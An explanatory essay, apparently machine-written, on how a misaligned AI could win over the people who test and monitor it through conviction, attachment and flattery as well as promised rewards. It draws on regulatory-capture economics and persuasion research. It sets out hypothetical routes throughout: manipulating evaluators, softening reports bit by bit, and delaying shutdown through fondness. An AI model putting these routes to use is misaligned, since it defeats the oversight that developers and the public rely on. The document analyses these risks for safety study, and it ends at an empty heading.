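# Winning over an AI's overseers by conviction, attachment and status instead of promises

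## Overseers, inducements and why an AI's promises are hard to believe

An overseer is a person who tests an AI system, monitors it in use, corrects it or, if necessary, shuts it down, and who reports what they find. Software does part of this work, but people read the results and decide what happens next. Developers need overseers because they cannot yet guarantee that a system has the aims they meant to give it. A system with different aims is called misaligned, and one worry in AI safety is that a misaligned AI might win over its overseers.

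A human wrongdoer trying to win over an overseer would usually offer money. An AI under watch has very little to give, so it would mostly have to promise a later reward, and overseers have good reasons not to believe such a promise. It is much less clear whether this disbelief protects overseers when the AI promises nothing and they come to agree with it, grow fond of it or enjoy its praise.

### The three roles

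Oversight involves an AI, an overseer who watches it, and an organisation that wants it watched, which may be the developer, a regulator or an independent evaluator. Because the organisation relies on the overseer to find out things it does not know, a disloyal overseer is hard to catch.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, from October 2026, describes one such arrangement. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have hardware, office space and internal access at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. OpenAI has also announced agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*,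 one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this.

The most obvious favour an overseer can do for an AI is to write a lenient report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle in which evaluators test a model, developers fix it, evaluators test it again, and the company then decides whether to release it. If the tests catch the model lying or doing things nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose this or postpone the release. A lenient report can therefore lead to the release of a model that would otherwise have been held back. It would also be hard to recognise. Researchers told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world. Honest evaluators can therefore disagree about what the results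 mean, and a biased reading can pass for a generous one. A single report can also affect several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the nonprofit's assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Access is worth at least as much. OpenAI's assessors may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. An overseer with this access who favoured the AI could tell it how the monitoring works, widen its permissions or, at the extreme, copy it to a machine outside the developer's control. Overseers can also help an AI by doing nothing. The EU's AI Act, excerpted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says a person overseeing a high-risk system should have powers such as overriding or reversing its output and halting it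 with a "stop" button, but these protect no one if the overseer chooses not to use them.

### Why a stronger AI need not pay

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes, imagines AI systems recruiting human allies to rent servers and acquire property for them. Besides manipulation, deception and threats, Karnofsky lists a sincere offer, in which the AIs say they expect to end up in charge and "we'll treat you better when we do". The AIs might mean this when they say it and still act differently later.

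Political scientists call this the commitment problem and use it to explain wars. War destroys things that both sides want, so in principle there is nearly always a peaceful split that both would prefer. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein illustrates this with a simple model. Two sides dispute a pot worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning all of it by fighting, but fighting destroys a fifth of it. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, and both do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4. But a split is only worth having if each side can count on the other to stick to it. The political scientist Robert Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that states have no authority above them, so they may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement and may later have reasons to break it.

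Those reasons grow when one side is getting stronger. Suppose humanity and an AI agree today on equal shares, but by the next round of bargaining the AI's chance of winning a war has risen from 50% to 90% (the second-round figures are illustrative). Fighting is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the AI, so it will no longer settle for 0.5, and humanity can keep 0.28 at best. Humanity can foresee this, which makes today's agreement worth much less than it looks. Goldstein expects this kind of shift because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI systems may increasingly help build better ones.

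Goldstein writes about AI and humanity as wholes, so applying the argument to one overseer extends it. The fit is imperfect, since an overseer is not choosing between a deal and a war. But the order of events is the same, because the overseer delivers now and the AI delivers later, when it may have no reason to. Goldstein's special case of bargains that themselves shift the balance of power fits the overseer particularly well. A bargain over an AI's off-switch is one example, because people who give up the switch give up their means of holding the AI to its side. An overseer who trades away access or release is in much the same position.

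### Courts, assets, successors and power

For a single overseer there are at least four obstacles between the promise and the payment.

No court will enforce an AI's promise to an overseer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* notes that AIs are not legal persons and so cannot rely on the legal system to uphold their contracts. (A schemer is a misaligned AI that works against its developers strategically and in secret.) The essay is mostly about promises from people to AIs, and it proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold money and make contracts on an AI's behalf. An organisation can set up such a foundation openly, but an overseer cannot do so for a side deal, which is a hidden agreement between an overseer and the party being overseen, at the expense of the overseer's employer. Secrecy rules out trustees and written contracts. It also prevents reputation from holding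 the AI to its promise, since nobody else would learn that the AI had broken it. Economists have modelled such deals among humans at length.

The AI can also hand over very little in advance. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that AIs lack the legal capacity to own property and that people could easily take away any money they held. This is probably the weakest of the obstacles. Karnofsky imagines AIs rewarding their allies with inventions and instructions for making money, and an overseer who receives something valuable up front does not need to trust the AI to deliver later. Close monitoring makes such a transfer risky, but the obstacle shrinks as developers give AI agents more freedom to act.

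An AI that makes a promise to an overseer may also no longer exist when the time comes to keep it, or may have no record of making it. Redwood Research argues that an early misaligned AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete, and that those successors may well not share its goals. The developer may retrain the model in the meantime. Even without retraining, an AI by default forgets a negotiation once it is over.

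Finally, suppose that the AI survives, remembers and gains power. It could then easily keep its promises, but it would no longer need the overseer. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI far more capable than people would have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it for breaking it. People often stay honest with each other because they expect to deal with each other again. That stops working once one side is strong enough to treat the current deal as the last, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite rulers who rose to power and then betrayed backers they no longer needed.

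An AI's promise can be hard to believe even if the AI isn't lying. A weaker AI might sincerely promise something and still be unable to bind the stronger system it becomes, much as few adults feel bound by what they promised at the age of four, though that comparison has limits. The hearer can't tell a promise that will be kept from one that won't, just as a buyer may be unable to tell a working used car from a broken one. Honest car sellers then lose business because of the dishonest ones.

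These predictions are about systems that do not exist yet, and they allow some chance that an AI would keep its promise. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that weaker AIs may keep deals and that some rulers rewarded their supporters generously. An overseer therefore has no grounds for putting the chance at exactly zero, but a low chance is enough to justify refusing most offers.

### The basic calculation

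Let p be the chance that the AI pays, B the value of the reward to the overseer, and C the expected cost of the breach. C includes the risk of losing the job or facing prosecution, and also whatever weight the overseer gives to betraying an employer and endangering other people. An overseer who goes by these quantities alone accepts only if

p × B > C.

Suppose an AI offers its overseer a reward worth 1,000,000 for a breach that has an expected cost of 50,000 to the overseer. If the overseer puts the chance of payment at 1%, the offer is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. This is less than the expected cost, so the overseer refuses.

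The assumptions need not be very pessimistic for p, the chance that the AI pays, to be as low as 1%. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of still existing in recognisable form when the payment is due, a 25% chance of having the means to pay if it does exist, and a 20% chance of still being willing if it has the means. Then p = 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1%. To change the overseer's mind, the AI would have to raise p above 5%, or raise the reward above 5,000,000 with p unchanged.

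Offering a larger reward may not make an AI's promise more persuasive. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that a generous offer can partly make up for low credibility, but that credibility tends to fall as offers grow. The post discusses human offers to AIs, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI's offers to its overseers. If the AI offers 10,000,000 and the overseer's estimate of p drops to 0.1%, the offer is still worth 10,000.

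However, the result depends heavily on C. An overseer who thinks nobody would notice one softened paragraph in a long report might put the cost of softening it at 5,000, and then even a promise with a 1% chance of payment would be enough. Disbelief therefore protects much better against large breaches than against small favours.

### Inducements with no payment to doubt

An inducement is anything that makes an overseer more willing to favour the AI, whether or not anyone intended that effect. A promise of money is an inducement, but so are conviction, attachment and status, which involve no promised payment.

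An overseer won over by conviction comes to believe that the AI's aims are right. For example, an evaluator might spend weeks questioning a model about how it would run medical research, conclude that it would do this better than the people now in charge, and leave evidence of the model's disobedience out of the report. An overseer won over by attachment comes to care about the AI or their relationship with it. An engineer who has worked alongside the same model for a year might keep putting off its shutdown because it feels like abandoning a colleague. Status works through the overseer's standing or role. A model might keep telling a tester that nobody else understands it so well, and the tester, who enjoys being that person, might drop questions that could spoil this. Similar routes of influence among humans appear in Herbert Kelman's work on why people accept influence and James Kwak's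 work on regulators who come to favour an industry without taking bribes.

The calculation can show where these inducements act. Call V the value that favouring the AI already has for the overseer, apart from any later reward. The overseer now favours the AI if

p × B + V > C.

An overseer who refuses to believe any promise sets p to zero, which removes the first term and leaves V > C. Conviction can also reduce C. If 30,000 of the 50,000 came from the overseer's sense of doing wrong, that part disappears once the overseer thinks the breach is right. The remaining 20,000 is personal risk, and people accept personal risks for causes they believe in.

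On the arithmetic alone, refusing to trust an AI's promises does nothing against conviction, attachment and flattered status, because p appears in neither V nor C. But this assumes that distrust applies only to payment. An overseer who is used to asking whether the AI would ever pay may also start asking whether it believes its own arguments, whether its affection means anything, and why it is being so complimentary. If distrust does spread this way, it could lower V as well as p.

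## The view that refusing to trust an AI's promises is protection enough

The most reassuring view is that an overseer who believes none of an AI's promises is safe. This view holds that people betray a duty for something they expect in return, and that an AI whose promises they don't believe has nothing to offer them. They may enjoy its praise or find its arguments interesting, but few would risk a career over either.

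No author defends this view without qualification. It has to be pieced together from research on the economics of collusion and on persuasion, and some of those researchers would reject the result.

### A side deal needs someone to enforce it

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of an organisation in which a principal sets the goals, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent for the principal. The supervisor and the agent can strike a side deal. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published in final form in 1991) adapted the model to a regulated firm, a regulatory agency and the US Congress.

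The firm's costs are either low or high, and at first only the firm knows which. Congress has to pay enough to keep a high-cost firm in business, so a low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one and keep the difference. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs. It can't forge proof, so it can lie only by claiming to have found none when it has. A low-cost firm will pay the agency to do this, because the proof would wipe out its extra profit.

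Suppose this extra profit is 100 (the figures are illustrative). Bribes carry a risk of prosecution, and officials would rather have cash than its equivalent in dinners, so suppose also that the firm has to spend 1.25 to give the agency something worth 1. The most it can offer is then 100 / 1.25 = 80, and Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency a bonus of 80 for proof. More generally, if the firm has S at stake and loses λ on every 1 it transfers, the bonus has to be at least

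S / (1 + λ).

Laffont and Tirole find that Congress should also reduce S by giving high-cost firms weaker incentives to cut costs. This makes production less efficient but leaves low-cost firms with less hidden profit to protect.

All of this assumes that the firm pays. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) note that economists usually treat such agreements as enforceable, and examine what happens when they are not. The regulator acts first, by hiding the proof and giving up the bonus. If the two deal only once, the firm can then safely keep all of its 100, so a regulator who expects this reports the proof. Laffont and Tirole's formula gives the same result, because as λ grows without limit, the necessary bonus falls to zero and a flat salary is enough.

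An AI's promise fits the formula quite well. If an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI will pay, the AI has to promise 100 for every 1 that the overseer will count on, so 1 + λ is 100. The formula then gives the p × B of the basic calculation, where B can be at most the AI's own stake in the report.

Enforcement doesn't always need a court, though. De Chiara and Schwarz show that a patient firm dealing with one regulator after another can make its promises credible by hiring the lenient ones. Each hiring shows the next regulator that leniency is rewarded, which a secret bribe can't do, and the firm can always claim it wanted the person's expertise. A misaligned AI would find this hard to copy, since it has no jobs to give and a conspicuous reward would draw attention to the overseer. It might come closest by openly doing its best work for friendly testers, which could pass for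 ordinary good service.

If Anyone Builds It adds a reason to doubt even an AI that seems honourable. People sometimes keep promises when they have nothing left to gain, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this is an accident of evolution. The benefits of a good reputation come far in the future, so natural selection could more easily produce a general distaste for cheating than people who kept their word only when their reputation depended on it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would give an AI the same distaste. They expect that if developers did train an AI to value keeping deals, the resulting preference would turn into something strange and unhelpful once the AI became far more capable.

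In principle, it is possible to tell which promises will be kept. Yudkowsky and Soares describe simple programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate too. Two such programs do cooperate, even without a court or any prospect of meeting again. But people can't read an AI's mind this way, and if the AI supplies tools for checking its honesty, they can't tell whether the tools work.

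Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing a deal in which humanity lets an AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the future. They don't discuss single overseers. The problem of checking probably carries over, because an overseer acting in secret has even fewer ways to check than humanity as a whole. The AI's motive for cheating is less certain, since a reward for one person would cost a superintelligence almost nothing. (Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not give up even small amounts to keep its word.)

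Even if AIs would break their promises, overseers might still believe them, and only disbelief protects anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are much less reassuring on this point. They have seen many people deceive themselves about what would guarantee an AI's good behaviour, and they remark that humans don't look all that difficult to fool.

### Words and costly acts

The second half of the view is that an AI that can't pay can only talk, and that talk seldom persuades people to make sacrifices. The best support for this is *Not Born Yesterday*, in which the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us assume, because they have what Mercier calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, judge whether the speaker is competent and means well, and weigh the arguments. This guards them against harmful claims while still letting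 good evidence change their minds.

In an earlier review, Mercier (2017) found that religion, demagogues, propaganda, political campaigns, advertising, medical errors and rumours influence people much less than is often believed, and that beliefs are even less likely to catch on when acting on them has serious downsides. In the book, Mercier extends this to the propaganda of Nazi Germany and the Stalinist Soviet Union, calling it "surprisingly ineffective at changing people's minds" (quoted in strategy+business' *The evolution of trust*). On this account, an overseer should be very hard to win over, because the job involves suspecting the AI's intentions, and acting on its claims could have serious downsides.

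Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising in American election campaigns. Most of these experiments compared the choices of voters randomly selected for campaign contact with those of voters the campaign left alone. Kalla and Broockman added nine studies of their own with an organisation that canvasses door to door.

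In the existing experiments, contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800, which Kalla and Broockman treat as zero. The average in their own studies was also zero, and these studies increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold. Voters give up almost nothing by switching their vote. A defender of the view could say that if a canvasser can't persuade them to do that, an AI is unlikely to talk an evaluator into risking prosecution.

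But Kalla and Broockman's explanation for the zero doesn't fit overseers well. Close to a general election, voters have already heard the arguments from both sides, and most of them can use party labels to decide how to vote. Campaigns persuade people when there is no party label. In ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a proposal, the average effect was 3.23 points, or about one voter in 31. An overseer assessing a new model has no party label to go by either, and may learn about the model's character largely from the model. The overseer's position seems closer to that of a voter on a ballot measure than to that of a voter in a presidential election.

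Campaigns also seemed to have some effect when they contacted voters long before a general election and researchers measured the result immediately. The average effect was 2.13 points, although the interval just included zero. The effect had disappeared in the studies that measured again later. Such fading would protect an overseer against a scheme that took months, but a week of misplaced confidence could be enough, because an overseer signs a report only once.

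A small average effect is also less reassuring when an AI might need to win over only one overseer, because the average can hide the people who matter most. Suppose that 50 overseers could each do serious damage alone and that each responds independently. The chance that at least one gives way is about 6% at a rate of 0.13%, and about 81% at a rate of 3.23%. These rates come from votes, and a breach of duty is much harder to bring about, so neither figure estimates the real risk.

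Persuaders can also look for the people most likely to respond. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that their partner organisation ran experiments early in the campaign to find persuadable voters. In one state, this method gained 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, past experience and intuition. An AI that talks to many overseers could similarly learn which appeals work on which of them.

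Mercier's account has limits as a defence. Vigilant people remain open to good arguments, so an AI with a good argument for a bad conclusion may still persuade them. Mercier also thinks people who accept misguided ideas usually do so because the ideas fit what they already believe. An overseer who already distrusts the people in charge would then be easier to convince that an AI should replace them. Small favours also need very little persuasion. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* grants that responding to a minor nudge is no sign of gullibility when the person loses nothing either way, as with two nearly identical brands of toothpaste, but adds that this leaves room for manipulation. An overseer choosing between two defensible wordings of a finding is in a similar position.

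All of this evidence is about humans influencing humans, mostly through brief or mass communication. Experiments in which an AI does the persuading are more directly relevant.

### Capture without a promise

Laffont and Tirole themselves list several ways an industry can influence an agency, and not all of them depend on promised payment. Bribes are possible but uncommon, and hopes of a later job are more widespread. The industry can also work through elected officials who have power over the agency, using campaign money or the votes of employees and shareholders. They also list two influences that don't have to involve a promise: personal relationships, which give officials a reason to treat people in the industry kindly, and the agency's "concern for tranquility", which an industry can satisfy by not criticising the agency in public.

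To keep the mathematics manageable, Laffont and Tirole then treat everything on the list as money that the firm transfers at some cost. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves out the differences between payment and friendship that matter most here. A firm can hold back a payment until it gets what it wants, and the regulator can doubt that the payment will come, whereas a friendship already exists when the regulator writes the report. A friendship may also cost the firm very little, in which case the firm's stake no longer limits how strongly it can influence the regulator. In the example above, a bonus of 80 matches the largest bribe the firm could afford, but it might not outweigh a regulator's reluctance to hurt a friend.

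The conversion into money also leaves out any change in the regulator's beliefs. A corrupt agency in the model has proof, understands it and hides it, and Laffont and Tirole treat the agency's search effort as fixed. But an overseer who becomes convinced that an AI means well may run fewer tests, or read a worrying transcript as a misunderstanding, and then sincerely report that there was nothing to find. A bonus for handing over proof does little in this case, because the overseer doesn't recognise the evidence as proof.

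Even when side deals are impossible, the agency might not report honestly. On a flat salary it earns the same whatever it reports, so it tells the truth only because it has no reason to lie, and a slight fondness for the firm would be enough to give it one. Most real overseers have more to lose by lying, but that loss is the C in the basic calculation, and refusing to believe promises does not raise it.

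An overseer's feelings might also make an AI's promises believable. De Chiara and Schwarz note that economists often justify the assumption of enforceable side deals by appealing to emotions, reciprocity and reputation. If this is right, a regulator may trust a promise from a friend that they would not trust from a stranger. An overseer who had grown attached to an AI could come to trust its promises in the same way. Attachment would then raise p as well as V, weakening the overseer's disbelief when it was most useful.

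Other economists have modelled capture without a side deal. In Acemoglu's *Monitoring and Collusion* (1994), auditors conceal bad news to keep their well-paid positions, because the manager they are auditing can replace them. The model depends on a credible threat of dismissal. An AI normally has no say in who oversees it, so the model applies better to an outside evaluator's relationship with the developer.

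The model in Agrell and Gautier's *A theory of soft capture* (2010) comes closer to an AI's situation. A government pays a regulator to gather information about a firm, and the firm offers the regulator less accurate information for free. The regulator passes this on, saves the cost of investigating and still collects the fee, while the firm keeps more of its hidden profit. Neither side owes the other anything afterwards. As a real example of regulators relying on industry information, Agrell and Gautier cite the US workplace safety agency, which used an estimate by industry consultants that a rule on vinyl chloride would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was around $228–278 million.

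An overseer who lets a model summarise its own test logs saves effort in much the same way. The model has promised nothing, so refusing to trust its promises would not protect the overseer, who would have to doubt the summary itself.

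## The view that conviction, attachment and status work without any promise

The opposing view is that overseers can come to favour an AI without making any deal with it, so they have no promise to distrust. Someone who holds this view can accept everything economists have found about how hard it is to bribe people and still argue that conviction, attachment and a flattered sense of status avoid most of the difficulty.

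### Both sides of a bribe have to trust each other

In *Making corrupt deals*, the economist Lambsdorff (2009) quotes a 1985 horoscope from an Indian newspaper that advised Virgos who were paying a bribe to "see that the job is done". The advice was sensible because no court will help a briber if the official takes the money and does nothing, or an official if the briber never pays.

When an AI offers an overseer a bribe, the overseer has to trust the AI to pay, and the AI has to trust the overseer to deliver. Paying in advance would remove the overseer's risk but increase the AI's, because an overseer who already has the reward can still write an honest report, which the AI may never see. The AI's biggest risk is probably that the overseer tells the developer about the offer, since an attempted bribe is strong evidence of misalignment.

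Lambsdorff argues in *Deterrence and Constrained Enforcement* that governments can deter bribery with heavy penalties or by making corrupt deals harder to enforce, so that each side fears betrayal. An overseer's disbelief in an AI's promises works in the second way, so it helps only if there is a deal to disrupt.

An AI that wins over an evaluator by conviction doesn't need to offer a deal. An evaluator who believes that the AI would run medical research better than the people now in charge wants it released, and needs no other reward. The AI doesn't have to check that the evaluator delivers, because the evaluator is acting for their own reasons. But the evaluator still relies on the AI to behave as expected after its release, so doubt about its stated aims could matter even when no reward was promised.

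Attachment also removes the overseer's problem, because an engineer who is fond of a model already has the relationship. It removes the AI's problem for as long as the fondness affects what the engineer does. *Corrupt Relational Contracting* (Lambsdorff and Teksoz, 2002) suggests that even ordinary corrupt deals rest mainly on existing ties, such as long-term business dealings or membership of the same political party. Among humans, then, a relationship can make both sides keep to a bribe, as a court would with a legal contract, and it can also lead to the same favour without a bribe.

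Flattery spares the overseer from having to trust an AI's promise, but it gives the AI less assurance of getting what it wants. A tester has already enjoyed the praise by the time the report is due and can still write a harsh one, much as an official can take a bribe and then do nothing. Flattery works only if the tester wants more of it or has taken on a role that a harsh report would put at risk, such as being the one person who really understands the model.

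### Kelman's three processes

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman developed a model in the 1950s that helps explain these differences. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) distinguishes three processes by which one person accepts influence from another. Each process has its own causes and produces the new behaviour under different conditions.

| Process | Why the person accepts influence | Source of the influencer's power | When the behaviour appears |
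|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval | Control over things the person needs | When the influencer can observe it, directly or indirectly |
| Identification | To keep a satisfying relationship that is part of how the person sees themselves | Attractiveness, meaning qualities that make the relationship desirable | When the relationship and the person's role in it are on their mind |
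| Internalisation | Because the behaviour fits the person's own values | Credibility, meaning expertise and trustworthiness | Whenever those values bear on the issue |

The techniques differ too. Compliance comes from limiting a person's choices, identification from making clear what a role requires, and internalisation from changing how people think they can best achieve what they already value. An AI could therefore convince an evaluator without changing the evaluator's values. An evaluator who already wants cures for diseases only needs to start believing that releasing the model is the way to get them.

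Kelman's *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) reported the original test of the model. Black college freshmen in the United States listened to one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to control things the students needed, another seemed attractive and another seemed credible. The fourth, for comparison, was low in all three respects.

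The students then gave their own opinions on three questionnaires. For the first, the speaker was on their minds and would see their answers. For the second, the speaker was still on their minds but wouldn't see the answers. For the third, the speaker wouldn't see the answers and nothing reminded the students of the speaker.

The results matched the model. Among students who had heard the powerful speaker, the change in opinion depended on surveillance. For the attractive speaker it depended on having the speaker in mind, and for the credible speaker it depended on neither.

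If overseers respond the same way, a bribed overseer will cheat only while the AI can check on them. An attached overseer will be more lenient with the model's chat window open than after two weeks on another project. A convinced overseer will be lenient anywhere. Status doesn't fit into a single row of the table. Kelman counts seeking approval as compliance, so a tester who just enjoys compliments should be lenient only when the AI can see the result. (It often can, for example if the tester asks the model to help draft the report.) A tester who has come to think of themselves as the model's special interpreter is closer to identification, and will be lenient even when the AI can't see the result.

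The experiment studied how humans influence other humans, and it measured opinions after a single recording. It is good evidence that the three processes differ, but we can't use it to estimate how often an AI would trigger any of them in someone whose job is to be suspicious.

Two of Kelman's other experiments suggest that an AI's inability to reward people may be less of a handicap than it seems. In one, published in 1953, seventh-grade students heard a message about comic books that went against their own views, then wrote essays on the subject. Kelman pressed one group to support the message and offered them an attractive, guaranteed reward for doing so, while giving the other group much more freedom. The first group conformed more in their essays, but the second group changed their minds more, even those who had argued against the message. Because Kelman varied the instructions along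 with the reward, the experiment can't show which caused the difference.

In the other experiment, from 1960, participants heard a recording that argued for a new programme of science education. One version linked support for the programme to groups the listeners admired, and another explained how the programme would promote personal responsibility. Among those who heard the explanation, the new attitudes depended less on thinking of the speaker, and listeners applied them more readily to other issues. An overseer convinced in this way might make decisions that favour the AI without being asked.

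*The Bases of Social Power* (French and Raven, 1959) divides influence into five kinds. Reward and coercive power come from the ability to reward and punish, legitimate power from an accepted right to give instructions, referent power from identification with the influencer, and expert power from superior knowledge. French and Raven say reward power depends on the size of the reward and on how likely the person thinks it is to arrive. These are the B and p of the basic calculation, so disbelief should weaken reward power in particular. Referent and expert power don't depend on whether the influencer can observe the result, and people are often unaware that referent power is affecting them.

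French and Raven also expect that rewards a person actually receives, not just promised ones, will gradually make the giver more attractive and so increase the giver's referent power. An AI that does useful work for its overseer every day gives rewards of this kind, and the overseer doesn't need to believe a promise to receive them.

Expert power depends on people trusting the expert to tell the truth, so overseers who suspect an AI of deceiving them should be harder to influence through its expertise. But French and Raven treat the logic of an argument as a separate influence that doesn't rely on trust, and they describe experiments in which the effect of distrust faded. People who heard facts from an unreliable source resisted the conclusion at first, but later moved towards it because they forgot the source faster than the facts. Their resistance returned when the experimenters reminded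 them of the source. French and Raven offered most of their scheme as hypotheses that nobody had yet tested systematically.

### What rules against bribery leave open

The legal scholar Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, applies similar ideas to professional overseers. In the two decades before the 2008 crisis, American bank regulators generally adopted the policies that banks wanted. Kwak doubts that the hope of a well-paid job in banking fully explains this, and proposes that regulators also absorb an industry's outlook through identity, status and relationships.

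Identity matters because people favour members of their own group, even when the group is trivial. In an experiment by Chen and Li, participants gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders, and were more likely to reward them and less likely to punish them. Goette, Huffman and Meier similarly found that trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons. Kwak describes how staff setting up the new consumer protection agency visited a large bank in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for a visitor. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regulator, which kept staff on site.

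Evaluators inside an AI company could come to feel the same way about it. It is less obvious that anyone would see an AI as a member of their group, although an engineer who counts the model as part of "our team" may be getting close.

People also defer to those with high status, even when that status is irrelevant. Ball and Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and awarded some of them stars, supposedly for their scores but in fact more or less at random. The participants then played a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Players with stars received better offers. Kumru and Vesterlund found in research on charitable giving that low-status participants were more likely to copy high-status participants who gave first than high-status participants were to copy low-status ones.

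Kwak argues that people adopt the ideas of prestigious groups partly to share in the prestige. This mechanism concerns the influencer's status, whereas flattery raises the status of the person flattered. The two are connected because the desire to share in prestige may lead a tester to value praise from an AI known for its brilliance more than praise from a mediocre one.

Relationships influence people because people care what others think of them, especially those they see often. Mas and Moretti found that supermarket cashiers' productivity depended on the productivity of the cashiers directly behind them, who could watch them work, but not when their shifts rarely overlapped. Kwak also quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little" after a 2009 meeting with US Treasury officials. Waldman came away flattered, grateful and more sympathetic to them,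 although Kwak notes that the only material benefit to those who attended was cookies.

In all of these experiments, humans influence other humans, mostly strangers playing for small sums. The experiments support Kwak's mechanisms one at a time, but they don't show that the mechanisms changed banking policy. Kwak admits that researchers will rarely be able to show that cultural capture determined what a regulator did.

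One of Kwak's own examples shows the difficulty. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest, so only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. The regulator may have been siding with the bank, or it may have been interpreting the statute as it honestly understood it. There was also a respectable argument that a single set of rules would make credit cheaper. An overseer's generous reading of an ambiguous test result would be just as hard to classify.

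Later researchers have tried to make cultural capture easier to observe. In *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, Li (2023) describes capture through culture in an ethnographic study of how digital trade rules were made. Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural Capture Among Regulators*, reviewed 39 studies and proposed 33 behavioural signs that researchers could look for. They conclude that capture in established democracies usually has less to do with bribery than with such social processes. Studies of Dutch bank supervisors have tried to measure these effects directly. But cultural capture is nearly impossible to prove or refute in a particular case, so Kwak's account is more useful as a warning about what could happen than as an estimate of how often it does.

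Kwak warns that if regulators guard only against material self-interest, the process will be "protected from bribery but not from the other influences wielded by motivated interest groups". Stricter rules may even lead industries to use those influences more. Kwak describes bribes, where they are legal, as the simplest and surest method, and expects industries to rely more on cultural capture as bribery becomes harder. An AI whose promises nobody believes is like an industry that can't bribe from the start. If it is trying to win over its overseers, it has every reason to use other kinds of influence.

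A regulator who has adopted an industry's ideas may also be harder to win back than a bribed one. Kwak points out that a regulator who sides with an industry out of self-interest would still accept a better offer from someone else. People who have adopted an industry's ideas because they carry prestige find it hard to see where their choices came from, and neither a higher offer nor a rational argument easily changes their minds.

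### Small favours and the benefit felt at once

The basic calculation used V for the value that favouring the AI already has for the overseer, apart from any later reward. Part of V can be a benefit that the overseer feels immediately, such as relief at not letting down a companion or the pleasure of remaining the model's favourite tester. Call this part v. If the overseer believes no promises and has no other reason to favour the AI, they do so only when

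v > C.

Suppose v is worth 5,000 to the overseer. That is too little to outweigh the expected loss of 50,000 from a serious breach, such as copying the model to an outside machine. But a small leniency, such as describing a worrying answer as "unusual", has an expected loss of only 1,000, so it leaves the overseer 4,000 better off. The overseer can do the same in the next report. After 50 reports the expected losses add up to 50,000, as much as for the serious breach, even though each decision looked worthwhile to the overseer.

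A promise would be much less effective here. If the overseer puts the chance of payment at 1%, the AI would have to promise more than 100,000 for each act of leniency, because 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000. The AI would also have to make an incriminating offer, which v does not require.

However, v includes only what the overseer gains by being lenient. If a model is equally warm after a harsh report and a gentle one, its warmth gives the overseer no direct reason to be gentle. v is the difference in how the overseer feels in the two cases, so an overseer who gets satisfaction worth 6,000 from working with the model after a gentle report, and 1,000 after a harsh one, has a v of 5,000. An attached overseer may feel guilty about a harsh report even if the model takes it very well, so the AI doesn't have to sulk to create this gap.

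The values of v and C may also change over 50 reports. Praise may become boring, and a colleague is more likely to notice a long run of softened reports than a single one. But an overseer who has called something harmless ten times would have to admit to ten mistakes to call it dangerous the eleventh time. We can't tell from the arithmetic which of these opposing effects is stronger.

Small favours also matter only if they add up to something the AI can use. A series of softened reports could lead to an early release, and an overseer can widen an AI's permissions one step at a time. It is much harder to split copying a model to an outside machine into steps that look harmless. Attachment and flattery therefore seem most dangerous where oversight consists of many small judgements.

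Conviction can also lead to the large breach. In the earlier example, it removed the overseer's sense of doing wrong, which cut the cost of the breach from 50,000 to 20,000. Someone who expects the AI to cure diseases might value the outcome at far more than 20,000.

### An AI that doesn't have to sell anything

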